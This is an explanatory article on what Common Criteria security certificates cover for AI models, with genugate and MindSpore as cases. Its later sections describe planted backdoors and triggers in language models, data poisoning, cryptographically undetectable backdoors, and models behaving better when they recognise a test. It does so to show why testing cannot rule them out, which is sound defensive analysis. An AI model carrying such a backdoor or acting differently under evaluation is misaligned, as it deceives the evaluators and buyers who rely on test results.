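# What a security certificate for an AI model covers: hidden behaviour, training data and later updates

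## What a security certificate says and what an AI model consists of

A security certificate for an IT product records that an independent laboratory checked one version of the product against claims written beforehand, and that a certification body accepted the laboratory's findings. The main international rules for such checks are the Common Criteria, published as the standard ISO/IEC 15408. Governments and large firms have long relied on the Common Criteria when buying smartcards, operating systems and network equipment. They now buy AI models too, some of them from developers that a foreign state can compel or influence, so they ask whether the same kind of certificate could show that a model is safe to use. Laboratories have already applied the method to AI software, including MindSpore, Huawei's framework for training and running models. How far a certificate helps depends on what it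 covers and on what a buyer of a model receives.

### A certificate for a firewall

The German company genua sells a firewall called genugate, which blocks or passes traffic between an organisation's network and the internet according to rules. The certification report for version 11.0 p0, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2026), shows how genua, a laboratory and BSI divided the work. genua applied for the certificate and supplied the security target, the document that sets out the security claims. secuvera, a laboratory that BSI recognises, examined the product against that document and finished on 19 February 2026. BSI monitored the evaluation, checked the outcome and issued the certificate four days later.

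A certificate's scope depends almost entirely on the security target. Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines this as a statement of security requirements for one particular product, based on a description of the security problem that the product should solve. That description includes threats, which always take the form of an agent doing something harmful to something of value, such as a hacker copying confidential files from a company network. The vendor then names the functions that counter the threats, and the laboratory gives its verdict on those functions. The vendor of genugate names eight, including data flow control, user authentication, logging and patch installation.

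The description also contains assumptions about the product's surroundings, which the laboratory does not test. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators treat every assumption as true. If a vendor assumes that the machine stands in a locked room or that its users are properly trained, the buyer is responsible for making that so. If the vendor cannot get the evidence needed to evaluate a third-party component, such as its source code, the component moves out of the evaluation and into the "operational environment", and the security target has to include the condition that the component works as intended. On a plain reading, a vendor who builds a product around somebody else's AI model could put the model in that environment.

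The target of evaluation is the exact set of parts that the laboratory examined, in a stated version and configuration. It can be much smaller than the product. The hardware edition of genugate consists of two separate machines in series, a gateway that inspects traffic in detail and a packet filter behind it. The only software in the target of evaluation is on the gateway, so the packet filter's own software is excluded, although the customer receives it. The target includes the German manuals but not the English ones. BSI also does not rate the strength of the encryption algorithms. The Common Criteria allow a vendor to submit part of a product, as long as the result is not presented as an evaluation of the whole. But a buyer who reads only that genugate is certified will misunderstand what secuvera examined.

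A protection profile is a reusable set of requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls, independent of how any vendor builds it. Government buyers or industry groups can write one so that competing products are evaluated against the same requirements. The security target for genugate follows no protection profile, so genua wrote the claims for its own product, and a buyer has to read the security target to learn what genua claims.

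Then there is the assurance level, or EAL, the part of a certificate that vendors like to print on brochures. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) sets out seven:

- At EAL1 the laboratory tests the product against its documentation and searches public sources for possible weaknesses. It can do this without the developer's help.
- EAL2 adds design information and the developer's own test results, and EAL3 adds controls on the place where the developer works.
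- At EAL4 the evaluators also get source code. The standard describes this as the highest level that a vendor is likely to find affordable for a product that already exists.
- EAL5 to EAL7 require increasingly formal, in the end mathematical, descriptions of the design. EAL7 is practical only for products with a very narrow job.

genugate holds EAL4 with four additions, one of which is the vulnerability analysis that the standard otherwise reserves for EAL6 and EAL7. (The level also travels badly. The European recognition agreement covers this certificate up to EAL4 components, the wider international one only up to EAL2 plus the handling of flaws.)

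A higher EAL means more scrutiny, but it doesn't necessarily mean more security. The Common Criteria have separate lists for what the product must do and how thoroughly the laboratory must check it, and the EAL comes entirely from the second. A vendor could claim a single modest function and have it examined at EAL6, while a competitor claims twenty and stops at EAL2. A pass near the top is still real evidence of strength, though only for the claimed functions, because from EAL2 upwards the product has to withstand an attacker of a stated skill, "basic" at EAL2 and "high" at EAL6 and EAL7. TechTarget's definition of the Common Criteria therefore slightly overstates the point when it says that a higher level shows only that the product went through more tests.

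Under BSI's conditions, the result holds only for the named version, in the evaluated configuration, and if the customer follows the guidance. BSI neither endorses the firewall nor gives a warranty for it, and the certificate expires in February 2031 because attack methods improve. The current edition of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), warns more generally that an evaluation is meaningful only for the properties it assessed and the methods it used, and that applying the standard to unsuitable products can produce "meaningless evaluation results". It is difficult to determine whether an AI model is a suitable product, and for which properties.

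### The parts of a deployed model

A European standard published in January 2026, ETSI EN 304 223, treats AI as a distinct category for security purposes. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) explains that this is because AI systems bring risks through their data pipelines, the behaviour of the model and the environment in which it runs. In everyday speech, "the model" covers all of these, so it helps to distinguish them.

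Training data is the text, code, images and other material the model learned from. Training code is the software that turned this material into a model, including the procedure for rewarding some answers over others. Training produces the weights, a very large set of numbers, stored in files, that determine what the model does with an input. An engineer can look in a firewall's source code for the line that blocks a port, but the weights contain no lines of code that set out what the model will do.

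The weights need several other components to hold a conversation. A tokenizer cuts text into fragments and assigns each a number, since the weights work only on numbers. A chat template, usually a short script that comes in the same download, joins the messages of a conversation into one long string and marks who wrote what. It deserves more attention than it gets, because it can insert text into every conversation. Inference software loads the weights and computes the replies. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before whatever the user types. Tools are other programs that the model can call, such as a web search, a mailbox or a command line. Hosting means the machines that all this runs on and the people who administer them.

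Who controls these parts depends mostly on how the developer supplies the model. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, but the download usually doesn't include the training data. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and customers reach it over a network. The same model can be supplied both ways.

| Part | Who can change it: open-weight model on the user's own machines | Who can change it: hosted model |
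|---|---|---|
| Training data and training code | The developer, by training a new version | The developer, by training a new version |
| Weights | The user, or a third party whose altered copy the user downloads | The provider |
| Tokenizer and chat template | The user, or that same third party | The provider |
| Inference software | The user, and the software's maintainers through updates | The provider |
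| System prompt | The user | The customer, though the provider may add text of its own |
| Tools | The user | The customer for tools it connects, the provider for built-in ones |
| Hosting | The user | The provider |

Downloading the weights therefore shifts a good deal of control to the user. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies are evaluating such models on secure infrastructure. In such a setup, the developer does not run the servers and cannot swap the files. But the weights still contain whatever behaviour they had when they were downloaded, so Ofonagoro argues that local deployment still requires testing, access controls and oversight.

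Somebody also has to choose which of these parts the target of evaluation includes. It could be the weights alone, the weights with their tokenizer and template, or a whole application. The British Standards Institution (a private body, unrelated to the German office with the same initials) chose the whole application for a test that it launched in October 2026 for products built on language models. The test includes the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. A good result therefore applies to that application, and not to another company's product that runs the same weights under a different system prompt.

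### Words for hidden behaviour, origin and change

A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately placed in a model and that appears only under a condition they know. For example, a coding assistant might normally write sound programs but add a weakness to login code when a request mentions a certain ministry. The trigger is the input or circumstance that activates the backdoor. Here it is the ministry's name, but it could also be a date, an odd string of characters, or the presence of a particular tool.

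Data provenance is the record of where training data came from and what people did to it. For example, a log might show that a developer collected news articles from named websites in a given month, removed the duplicates and had a second model label the rest. Model lineage is the same kind of record for models. Developers usually build on existing models. They fine-tune one (train it further on new examples), merge the weights of several, or distil one (train a new model on its outputs). If a bank's customer-service model is a fine-tuned version of a downloaded model, which its developer had distilled from a larger one, the lineage includes three models, and the bank may know about only one of them.

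An update channel is any route by which the model, or the software and instructions around it, can change after the evaluation. A provider uses one when it replaces a model's weights but keeps the product name. Ordinary products also have update channels, and a certificate can take them into account. Bundesdruckerei's *Unique Worldwide* (2021), a press release about the previous version of the genugate firewall, announced that BSI had for the first time accepted a patch-management component in a certification, as protection against malicious code in updates. This gives some assurance about how patches reach the firewall, but it cannot cover the content of patches written later.

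A backdoor is unwelcome behaviour that somebody planted in a model, but people often use the word for any unwelcome behaviour, whatever its cause. Suppose testers notice that the coding assistant produces weaker password checks whenever a request concerns one country's railway. If somebody planted that behaviour, it is a backdoor. If the tokenizer mishandles the accented letters in the railway's name, so that the model receives a garbled request and writes worse code, it is an accidental flaw. If the training data happened to contain a lot of old, careless code from that railway, and the model learned to associate the railway with such code, it is a bias learned from data.

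The user gets the same weak password check in each case. The Common Criteria list accidental errors and the intentional addition of malicious code side by side as sources of vulnerabilities. That is reasonable for a firewall, since the vendor has to repair the code either way, but the cause matters a great deal in a decision about a supplier. A tokenizer fault disappears once the tokenizer is fixed. A bias will probably show up across many similar requests, where ordinary statistics can detect it, and better data should reduce it. A backdoor implies an adversary who wanted it to stay hidden and who may have planted a second one. The outputs alone rarely show which of these the testers have found, because a weak password check looks the same whether or not someone intended it.

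In data poisoning, one of the risks that Help Net Security lists in its account of the ETSI standard, an outsider corrupts material that a developer later uses for training. If the outsider does so to install a triggered behaviour, the result is a backdoor, even though the developer knew nothing of it. If a developer deliberately trains a model to avoid or slant certain political subjects, a buyer may well object, but this is not a backdoor in the sense used here, because it needs no secret trigger and anyone who asks about those subjects can see it.

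### What buyers read into the word "certified"

Mariia Bakhtina, who studies certification at Masaryk University, agrees that most people take "certified" as a verdict on the product. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, an interview with Zorz (2026), she says it means only that the product met the criteria the vendor claimed, within the scope defined in the documents. A buyer who misreads an AI model's certificate in this way is likely to believe that somebody has already dealt with three questions.

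A laboratory can certify a product without checking for hidden behaviour, though a buyer may assume it would have noticed any in an AI model. When secuvera evaluated the genugate firewall, it checked eight functions, and the absence of secret behaviour was not one of them. Because the evaluation was at EAL4, the evaluators did have the source code, which gave them some chance of finding a crude backdoor.

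A firewall has no training data, so the genugate papers have no equivalent to a statement of what the developer trained an AI model on. Most buyers of AI would have little to compare such a statement with. Biometric Update cites British Standards Institution research in which only 28 percent of business leaders knew what data sources went into training or deploying their AI models.

The certificate for genugate names only version 11.0 p0. Even an unchanged product can look less secure over time, because vulnerabilities may become public later. Bakhtina's team found that this was true of roughly six in ten of the vulnerabilities matched to certified products, excluding smartcards. genua's customers can look up which version they are running, but customers of a hosted model often see only a product name, which can stay the same while the provider replaces the model's weights.

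## How an evaluation against a security target works when the product is an AI component

The Common Criteria set the steps of an evaluation in advance, so an AI component would go through the same steps as genua's firewall. The evaluator reviews the security target, reads the design documents, checks how the developer builds and delivers the product, runs tests, and then tries to break in. A companion document, the Common Evaluation Methodology, describes the minimum evaluators must do, according to *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a set of slides from atsec, which runs evaluation laboratories.

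Outsiders rarely learn how evaluations work in practice, because laboratories owe their clients confidentiality. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Patel, October 2026) draws on published documents and Patel's own experience evaluating network and server products at one American laboratory from 2019 to 2021. It sorts the ways evaluations go wrong into nine classes, from a badly drawn boundary to a product that changes after certification, but makes no claim about how often each failure occurs. It also describes in detail what evaluators get to see, which helps in working out what they would see of an AI model.

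### The five steps, applied to a set of weights

The evaluator first checks that the security target is complete and consistent. The product or its surroundings must address each threat, and each protection in the product needs a requirement that the laboratory can test. Under the Common Criteria, the evaluator accepts the vendor's list of threats without judging whether they are the right ones, so a security target for an AI model could pass this step without mentioning backdoors.

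For a set of weights, this step would settle whether they are inside the boundary and which file the certificate refers to. The file is easy to identify with a checksum, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Huawei's *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target* (2022) gives one for each software package, and a model developer could do the same for weights. Including the weights in the boundary is harder, because the vendor must then supply evidence about them. Patel advises vendors to name the person who will produce the design evidence for each component inside the boundary, and to move the boundary if they can't get a commitment. A company that has fine-tuned somebody else's model may well have nobody to name, in which case it should, on this advice, leave the weights out.

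The evaluator next examines the design documents to decide whether the design could deliver the security functions. These documents include a functional specification, which has to describe each interface precisely enough for the evaluator to compare it with the claims, and at EAL4 they also include the source code. A recurring problem, according to Patel, is a specification assembled from datasheets that explains what the product is for but not what its interfaces do. The vendor of a language model would struggle to avoid this. The model takes in text and returns text, and a specification can cover the format and maximum length but can't state which output each input will produce. Source code also helps less than usual. The evaluator could read the inference software and the training code, but the training code only shows how the developer meant to produce the weights.

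In the third step, the evaluator receives a list of everything that makes up the product, the procedures for changing and delivering it, and, from EAL3 upwards, evidence about security at the developer's sites. The evaluator then decides whether the developer controls what goes into the product and whether customers receive what the laboratory tested. A conventional evaluation would probably be most useful for an AI model at this step. It could establish who at the developer can replace the weights, whether anybody would notice, and whether the public download matches the tested file. A developer could also put its training data on the list, so that the evaluator checks who had access to it. That would help against an outsider who wants to poison the data, but it would do little against the developer, who runs the controls.

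In functional testing, the evaluator installs the product by following the vendor's instructions, repeats some or all of the developer's tests, adds others, and decides whether the product behaves as specified. Patel points out that in evaluations that use EALs, the vendor writes the test plan, and the evaluator measures its coverage against the vendor's own specification. The United States has moved to protection profiles that prescribe the tests. Those tests check one requirement at a time, so they do little to cover combinations of conditions.

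When the product is a set of model weights, functional tests would produce the percentage of test prompts that the model answered acceptably. This is evidence about how the model handles similar prompts. Refusals are harder to evaluate. When a network device rejects a forged certificate, the evaluator has to check that it did so for the right reason, and Patel asks vendors to build devices that log the reason. A model that declines to write malicious code produces no such log, and any explanation it offers is more output rather than a record of the reason.

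The last step is vulnerability analysis. The evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses, hypothesises ways to exploit the product, and tests whether an attacker of the stated skill could succeed. Patel thinks buyers read more into this step than into any other, though it is the step furthest from Patel's own hands-on work. The methodology can't prescribe how to find an unknown flaw, so the depth of the analysis depends on the evaluator's skill and the time left, and the vendor chooses the laboratory. Researchers found ROCA, a serious weakness in how some chips generated encryption keys, in products already certified at high assurance levels.

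The evaluator searches public sources by name, so if a vendor doesn't disclose that its model is a fine-tuned copy of another, the evaluator won't look up what researchers have published about the original. The break-in attempts could include manipulating inputs or tampering with stored weights. CEA-Leti's *Laying the groundwork for robust AI certifications* describes how researchers at the French institute significantly degraded image-recognition models by changing a handful of bits in the small devices that stored them. But such tests cover attacks from outside, and they wouldn't normally reveal something the developer had built in.

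### How an assumption takes a threat out of the evaluation

Since evaluators treat every assumption as true, a vendor can rule out a threat by assumption instead of building a defence against it into the product. The evaluator checks that the security target contains a matching instruction to the customer, but doesn't test whether any customer follows it.

Vendors often assume that administrators are trustworthy or that the product sits on a protected network. For example, sec-certs, a database of information extracted from published certificates, lists the assumptions A.TRUSTED_ADMINISTRATOR and A.NETWORK_SEGREGATION for a Huawei controller for mobile networks, certified in Spain. If a vendor assumed a trusted administrator, the verdict stands even if an administrator copies the customer records onto a USB stick and the product made this very easy. The laboratory also has no reason to find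 out what attackers could do on a separate network that the vendor assumed they can't reach.

These assumptions are reasonable for a bank that vets its own staff and runs its own network. They are much less reasonable for a hosted model, because the administrators work for the provider. If a state can compel the provider, the assumption about administrators excludes from the evaluation the very people the buyer is worried about. Patel gives a milder example, in which a vendor leaves password checking to the customer's central directory. Patel writes that each such step may make sense, but that enough of them "hollow the evaluation out".

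### MindSpore, the certified AI framework

Huawei's MindSpore, a programming library with published source code, is an example of AI software evaluated this way. SGS Brightsight, a laboratory in Delft, evaluated version 1.2 at EAL2 with the addition of ALC_FLR.2, which concerns the handling of reported flaws. TÜV Rheinland (2022) issued the certificate on 4 April 2022. It covers only version 1.2 in its evaluated configuration.

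The target of evaluation consists of three packages: MindSpore itself; MindArmour, a set of tools for attacking and protecting models; and MindInsight, which displays the progress of training. Huawei lists MindInsight as a component of the target but also describes it as an out-of-scope supporting tool. *Certification Report MindSpore 1.2* (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022) lists two security functions. One generates adversarial samples, which are images changed so slightly that a person sees the same picture but a model misclassifies it. The other hardens a model against such samples, mainly by training it on them.

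Huawei names a single threat, which is that an attacker alters an image in this way before a computer-vision model processes it. Language models don't come into it. Huawei then makes three assumptions:

- The IT environment is secure, so attackers can't get at data that is stored on the machines or moving between them.
- The application uses MindArmour properly, checks the format of its inputs, and relies on "a trusted training dataset".
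- Nobody uses the retraining functions while the model is in operation.

The assumption that the training dataset is trusted takes data poisoning out of the evaluation. Huawei doesn't define "trusted" in the assumption. It restates the assumption as an instruction that the application shall use a trusted training dataset, and a table in the security target records this as "Direct coverage". This follows the Common Criteria rules, but it leaves the customer responsible for the origin of the training data.

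Huawei also excludes from scope training a model on a dataset and running a trained model on new inputs, the main things people want a framework like MindSpore for. It writes that the evaluation concerns attack and hardening in general, "not the individual models themselves", so no trained model was in scope. Two well-known image classifiers, LeNet5 and ResNet50, serve only as test subjects for the tools.

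Huawei had to invent the requirements for these tests because the standard's catalogue contains nothing suitable for neural networks. In one test, ResNet50 correctly classifies 94.93 percent of the small photographs in a public collection called CIFAR10. Under a strong attack from the literature, its accuracy falls to zero. After hardening with MindArmour, the model classifies 43.55 percent of the attacked pictures correctly, and its score on ordinary pictures drops to 83.49 percent. Huawei set the thresholds for a repeat test at four fifths of these two results, so it counts the defence as effective if the model scores more than 34.84 percent on attacked pictures and 66.79 percent on ordinary ones.

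MindArmour could therefore pass this test while the hardened model misclassified almost two thirds of the attacked pictures. Classifying just over a third correctly is still much better than zero, and Huawei published the numbers, but a buyer who sees only the certificate learns none of this. Patel complains that the laboratory finishes an evaluation knowing a good deal about what it tested thoroughly and what it barely touched, and the certificate reduces this to pass or fail.

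The evaluators in Delft repeated all of Huawei's test cases and added some of their own, to see how well the adversarial samples worked on other models. For the break-in attempts, they attacked hardened models with samples from other AI frameworks. Brown and colleagues put the total testing effort at six weeks and report no exploitable vulnerabilities. The details are in a technical report that isn't public.

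Six weeks is a respectable effort for two functions, but the evaluation did not address other threats to MindSpore users. MindSpore's *Security Risk Description* warns that a model file can contain malicious code that runs when the software loads it. This threat is arguably more pressing than altered images for somebody who downloads models from the internet.

Version 1.9 followed in April 2024, at EAL4 with the same addition. Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) is an edited copy of the earlier document, with the same threat, practically the same assumptions and the same sentence about individual models. *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9* (Brown, 2024) lists the same two functions and the same exclusions, and again reports six weeks of testing. The higher level brought more design detail and source code into the evaluation, and the laboratory reused three existing audits of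 sites involved in developing and producing MindSpore. The extra scrutiny applied to the same narrow claim, so a bank that buys a model trained with MindSpore 1.9 learns no more about that model from the EAL4 certificate than it would from one at EAL2.

### The announcement, and other certificates with "AI" in the name

MindSpore's announcement of the first certificate was headlined "MindSpore Becomes World's First Trustworthy AI Framework Certified with CC EAL2+". It describes three capabilities: model security, privacy protection and explainability. The evaluation covered only part of model security. MindArmour contains privacy tools, which Huawei describes in the security target, but Huawei attached no security requirement to them, so the laboratory's verdict doesn't cover them. Explainability is not among the claims either. The announcement calls MindSpore a framework throughout and never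 states that models built with it are certified, though a reader in a hurry could easily think they are.

According to the announcement, MindSpore also worked with SGS Brightsight to set the security objectives. If this is accurate, the laboratory helped shape the claims it then checked, although some discussion between vendor and laboratory is normal and there was apparently no earlier AI framework to copy from.

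A search of published certificates found none whose target includes trained weights. The search could have missed one, partly because the records aren't organised by whether a target includes weights. sec-certs, for example, lists MindSpore 1.9 and the controller for mobile networks under "Other Devices and Systems". A closer look ruled out the promising candidates. In March 2025 the firewall maker Clavister announced EAL4+ certification for its "AI-powered" software, cOS Core 15. Three months later Clavister (2025) clarified that the AI functions are not part of the security target. Oracle AI Database 26ai received a Swedish certificate in December 2025, but the certificate, CSEC's *Oracle AI Database 26ai* (2025), lists the product type as a relational database and cites a protection profile for database management systems.

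Any new European certificate for an AI product will have to come from the EU's scheme, the EUCC, because national schemes in the EU had to stop issuing new certificates at the start of March 2026, according to atsec's *One year of EUCC*.

### Writing requirements for learned behaviour

According to Patel, a certificate for a model would be very hard to write. The maker of a network device can list the encryption methods and protocol versions it supports, and an evaluator can work through the list. A machine-learning component has no such list because its behaviour is a learned function. Its version changes whenever its weights do, and people discover its typical failures, such as adversarial inputs, rather than specifying them beforehand. Patel finds it unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should assert.

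Huawei's thresholds are one possible answer. They require the model to keep a certain accuracy under a certain attack on a certain dataset, which an evaluator can test. But this only works for attacks that somebody has already described, and a buyer worried about a backdoor doesn't know what the attack looks like.

Patel traces seven of the nine classes of failure to decisions that product teams could have made differently, such as copying claims from an older product. The other two come from the way the Common Criteria work. Better preparation can only reduce them, and AI components make both worse. The first is that vulnerability analysis has limits that attackers don't face, and the second is that products change after certification.

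A protection profile for AI would at least stop vendors from each choosing their own claims, as Huawei did. The International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome scheduled a presentation of one for 1 October 2026. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a modular profile for machine-learning systems with any type of model. It notes that current work on AI cybersecurity concentrates on exploiting the model itself. It proposes instead to use conventional vulnerability analysis and penetration testing on the AI-specific assets defined in prEN 18282, a draft European technical standard meant to support the EU's AI Act.

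This approach is attractive because laboratories already know how to do it. If the weights count as an asset, an evaluator can check whether an outsider could steal or replace them, much as with any other valuable file. The presenters believe that this can amount to a "solid" evaluation of an AI system. It probably can for theft and tampering, but it is much less convincing for hidden behaviour, since a backdoor may have been in the file before anyone began to guard it.

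### What other schemes check

Several other standards and schemes deal with AI more directly than the Common Criteria do, but they cover different things. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, covers security practices. Help Net Security counts 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to secure end of life, which vendors, integrators and operators can use as a shared baseline. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation's management system for AI, so the certificate covers the organisation's management rather than any of its models.

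The British Standards Institution's test for language-model applications is one of three schemes it announced on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update warns that AI assurance services of this kind are not interchangeable, and the differences matter to anyone hoping to learn about a model's weights.

| Standard or scheme | What an assessor would examine | What a good result would show about the weights |
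|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security practices over the life of an AI system | The developer or operator took recognised precautions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation governs its AI work | Nothing about any particular model |
| British Standards Institution: performance of language-model applications | Correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and quality of summaries | How they perform on the test inputs, inside one application |
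| British Standards Institution: risk management | How the developer identifies, controls and manages the risks of one product or model | The developer has a sound process for the risks it identified |
| British Standards Institution: high-risk biometric systems | Technical documentation, quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets | Possibly something about the data behind them |

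Biometric Update mentions a review of datasets for only one of the British Standards Institution's three schemes, the biometric one. That scheme is still a pilot and covers a small group of products, such as remote biometric identification and emotion recognition systems. Until the institution becomes a notified body under the AI Act, it can help a company prepare for the formal assessment but can't issue the regulatory certificate. The EU has postponed the requirements for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

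## Why passing tests does not show that a model has no backdoor

A model can get through a long series of tests without one unacceptable answer and still have a backdoor. The tests cover only a sample of possible inputs, and whoever plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that the sample is unlikely to include.

### What a run without failures establishes

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of requests, and a laboratory tests it on n requests drawn independently from the same pool. The chance that the laboratory sees no misbehaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the laboratory rules out any p for which this chance is below 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests with no misbehaviour, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 1 percent, and after 3,000 it is about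 0.1 percent.

The same formula gives the number of tests needed to catch something rare. If an assistant does something harmful in one of every 100,000 actions, a laboratory needs 299,572 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, according to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur compares such requirements with eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Passing every prompt in that suite gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 701 requests, far higher than one in 100,000. The table, from Kaur's calculations, gives the chance that a model with a given failure rate passes without any failures.

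| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur still argues against people who conclude from this that safety tests are worthless. If a model fails on 1 percent of prompts, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5 percent, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. Kaur also asks how much a clean run should shift the odds between two hypotheses, such as a given harm rate and half that rate. If the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, 520 clean tests multiply the odds of the lower rate by almost 14. If they are one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, the same result raises those odds by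 less than 3 percent. In that second case, a single failure among the 520 tests would be much stronger evidence than a clean run, since it would nearly double the odds of the higher rate.

These figures assume independent tests, but real test suites contain many rewordings of the same request. If prompts come in groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. It also matters whether the laboratory counts prompts or responses. Users receive responses, so they would want to know what share of responses is harmful. As Kaur points out, a reader can't work this out from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all.

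### Why the bound fails against an adversary

The rule of three bounds the failure rate for requests like those in the test. That bound is often good enough for accidental flaws, because nobody arranged for them to avoid the test, but someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try.

Suppose a laboratory tests the coding assistant that weakens login code whenever a request mentions a certain ministry. It runs 300,000 ordinary coding requests, none of which mentions the ministry, and finds nothing wrong. The ministry then installs the assistant with a system prompt that includes the ministry's name. Every request now contains the trigger, so the assistant weakens all the login code it writes there. The laboratory's bound of one failure in 100,000 requests is still correct for requests like those it tested, but it does not apply to the ministry's requests.

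Kaur states the general point: without an assumption that links the test requests to those in actual use, a clean run places no upper limit at all on the failure rate in use. There is some evidence that the two differ a good deal. Kaur compared two public suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The prompts within the suites resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. (The queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show how well the suites match the prompts of real attackers.)

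Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, distinguishes the chance ε that a test request contains the trigger from the chance δ that a request in actual use contains it. A laboratory that samples requests at random needs ln(1/η)/ε tests to hit the trigger with probability 1 − η. With η at 5 percent, that is about 3/ε tests, which is the rule of three again. But the buyer's risk depends on δ, which can be close to 1 while ε is close to 0. Srivastava proves that if the number of tests multiplied by ε is at most one sixth, any method of estimating the risk in use has a worst-case average error of at least 5/24 of δL, however it analyses the test outputs. Here L is the difference in harm between requests with and without the trigger. If every request in use contains the trigger and the result is always as harmful as possible, this minimum error is about 0.21 on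 a scale from 0 to 1.

A tester can choose each prompt based on earlier answers instead of sampling at random. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as an advantage of red-teaming, in which evaluators deliberately look for vulnerabilities, but says red teams may still miss important classes of risk. Srivastava shows that in the worst case choosing prompts this way doesn't help much. If the triggers are scattered at random and the model's other answers give no hint of them, a tester using m prompts will find one with probability at most mε, whatever the strategy. Real triggers aren't scattered at random, and real models may give hints, so a skilled tester could do better than this bound.

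Guessing an exact phrase is hopeless without such hints. Five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10²⁵ combinations, and a laboratory that tried a million every second would need about 300 billion years to try them all. A sensible tester would instead try names, dates and tools that an adversary might plausibly care about, and with access to the weights could also search inside the model. But *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) mentions published examples in which the trigger is not a particular phrase but a sentence structure, a style of writing or a statistical pattern across many words. Testers therefore have to guess the kind of trigger as well as the specific one.

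### How far a pass should change a buyer's mind

As an invented example, suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a backdoor. The laboratory's test detects 20 percent of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. Out of 10,000 such models, 100 have a backdoor. The test catches 20 of them and passes the other 80, along with all 9,900 clean models. So 80 of the 9,980 models that pass have a backdoor, which means a pass lowers the buyer's estimate only from 1 percent to about 0.8 percent.

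If the same test had raised an alarm, the buyer would be certain that the model has a backdoor, since there are no false alarms in this example. Testing is therefore still worthwhile, even though a pass is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

The result also depends heavily on the buyer's initial estimate of the chance that the model has a backdoor. A buyer who thinks the developer's government had both the motive and the means to plant one might start at 20 percent, and the same pass should lower that to about 17 percent. Two buyers can read the same test report correctly and still disagree about the model, mostly because they disagree about the supplier.

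A better test helps much more than a longer report on a weak one. If the test would find 90 percent of backdoors, a pass would lower the first buyer's estimate of the chance of a backdoor from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. To get below 0.1 percent with the weaker test, the buyer would need eleven passes, each with an independent 20 percent chance of finding the backdoor. Eleven laboratories using similar prompts wouldn't provide that independence, because they would probably all miss the same trigger. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from an expert who adapts each one to the previous answer as one trial, and requires an independent repetition to start from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

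The 20 percent is the hardest number to obtain. Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the property in question, so that evaluators can measure how often their procedure detects it. For backdoors, one team could plant a few and see whether another team finds them. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such reference models, but almost none publish the detection rate. Even a published rate would apply only to the backdoors that the laboratory thought of planting. It would also be too high if the model under evaluation can recognise a test and behave better during it. Kaur concludes that nobody can weigh a clean result without a measured rate. This seems right for backdoors, where the detection rate could plausibly be anything from very low to quite high.

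### Backdoors that are undetectable in theory

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that testers can't detect some backdoors, even with more skill and computing power. The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept aside. But a dishonest company can keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

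"Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the altered classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A computer with unlimited power might still tell them apart. Cryptographers apply the same standard to encryption, and it leads to two theorems with different conditions.

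One theorem applies to testers who can only send inputs and look at outputs. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, every procedure for training a classifier can be replaced by one that plants a backdoor, and these testers can't distinguish the resulting classifier from one trained with the original procedure. The backdoor works like a digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the holder of the key can produce. Testers can't find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. Even after seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor, they can't produce a new one.

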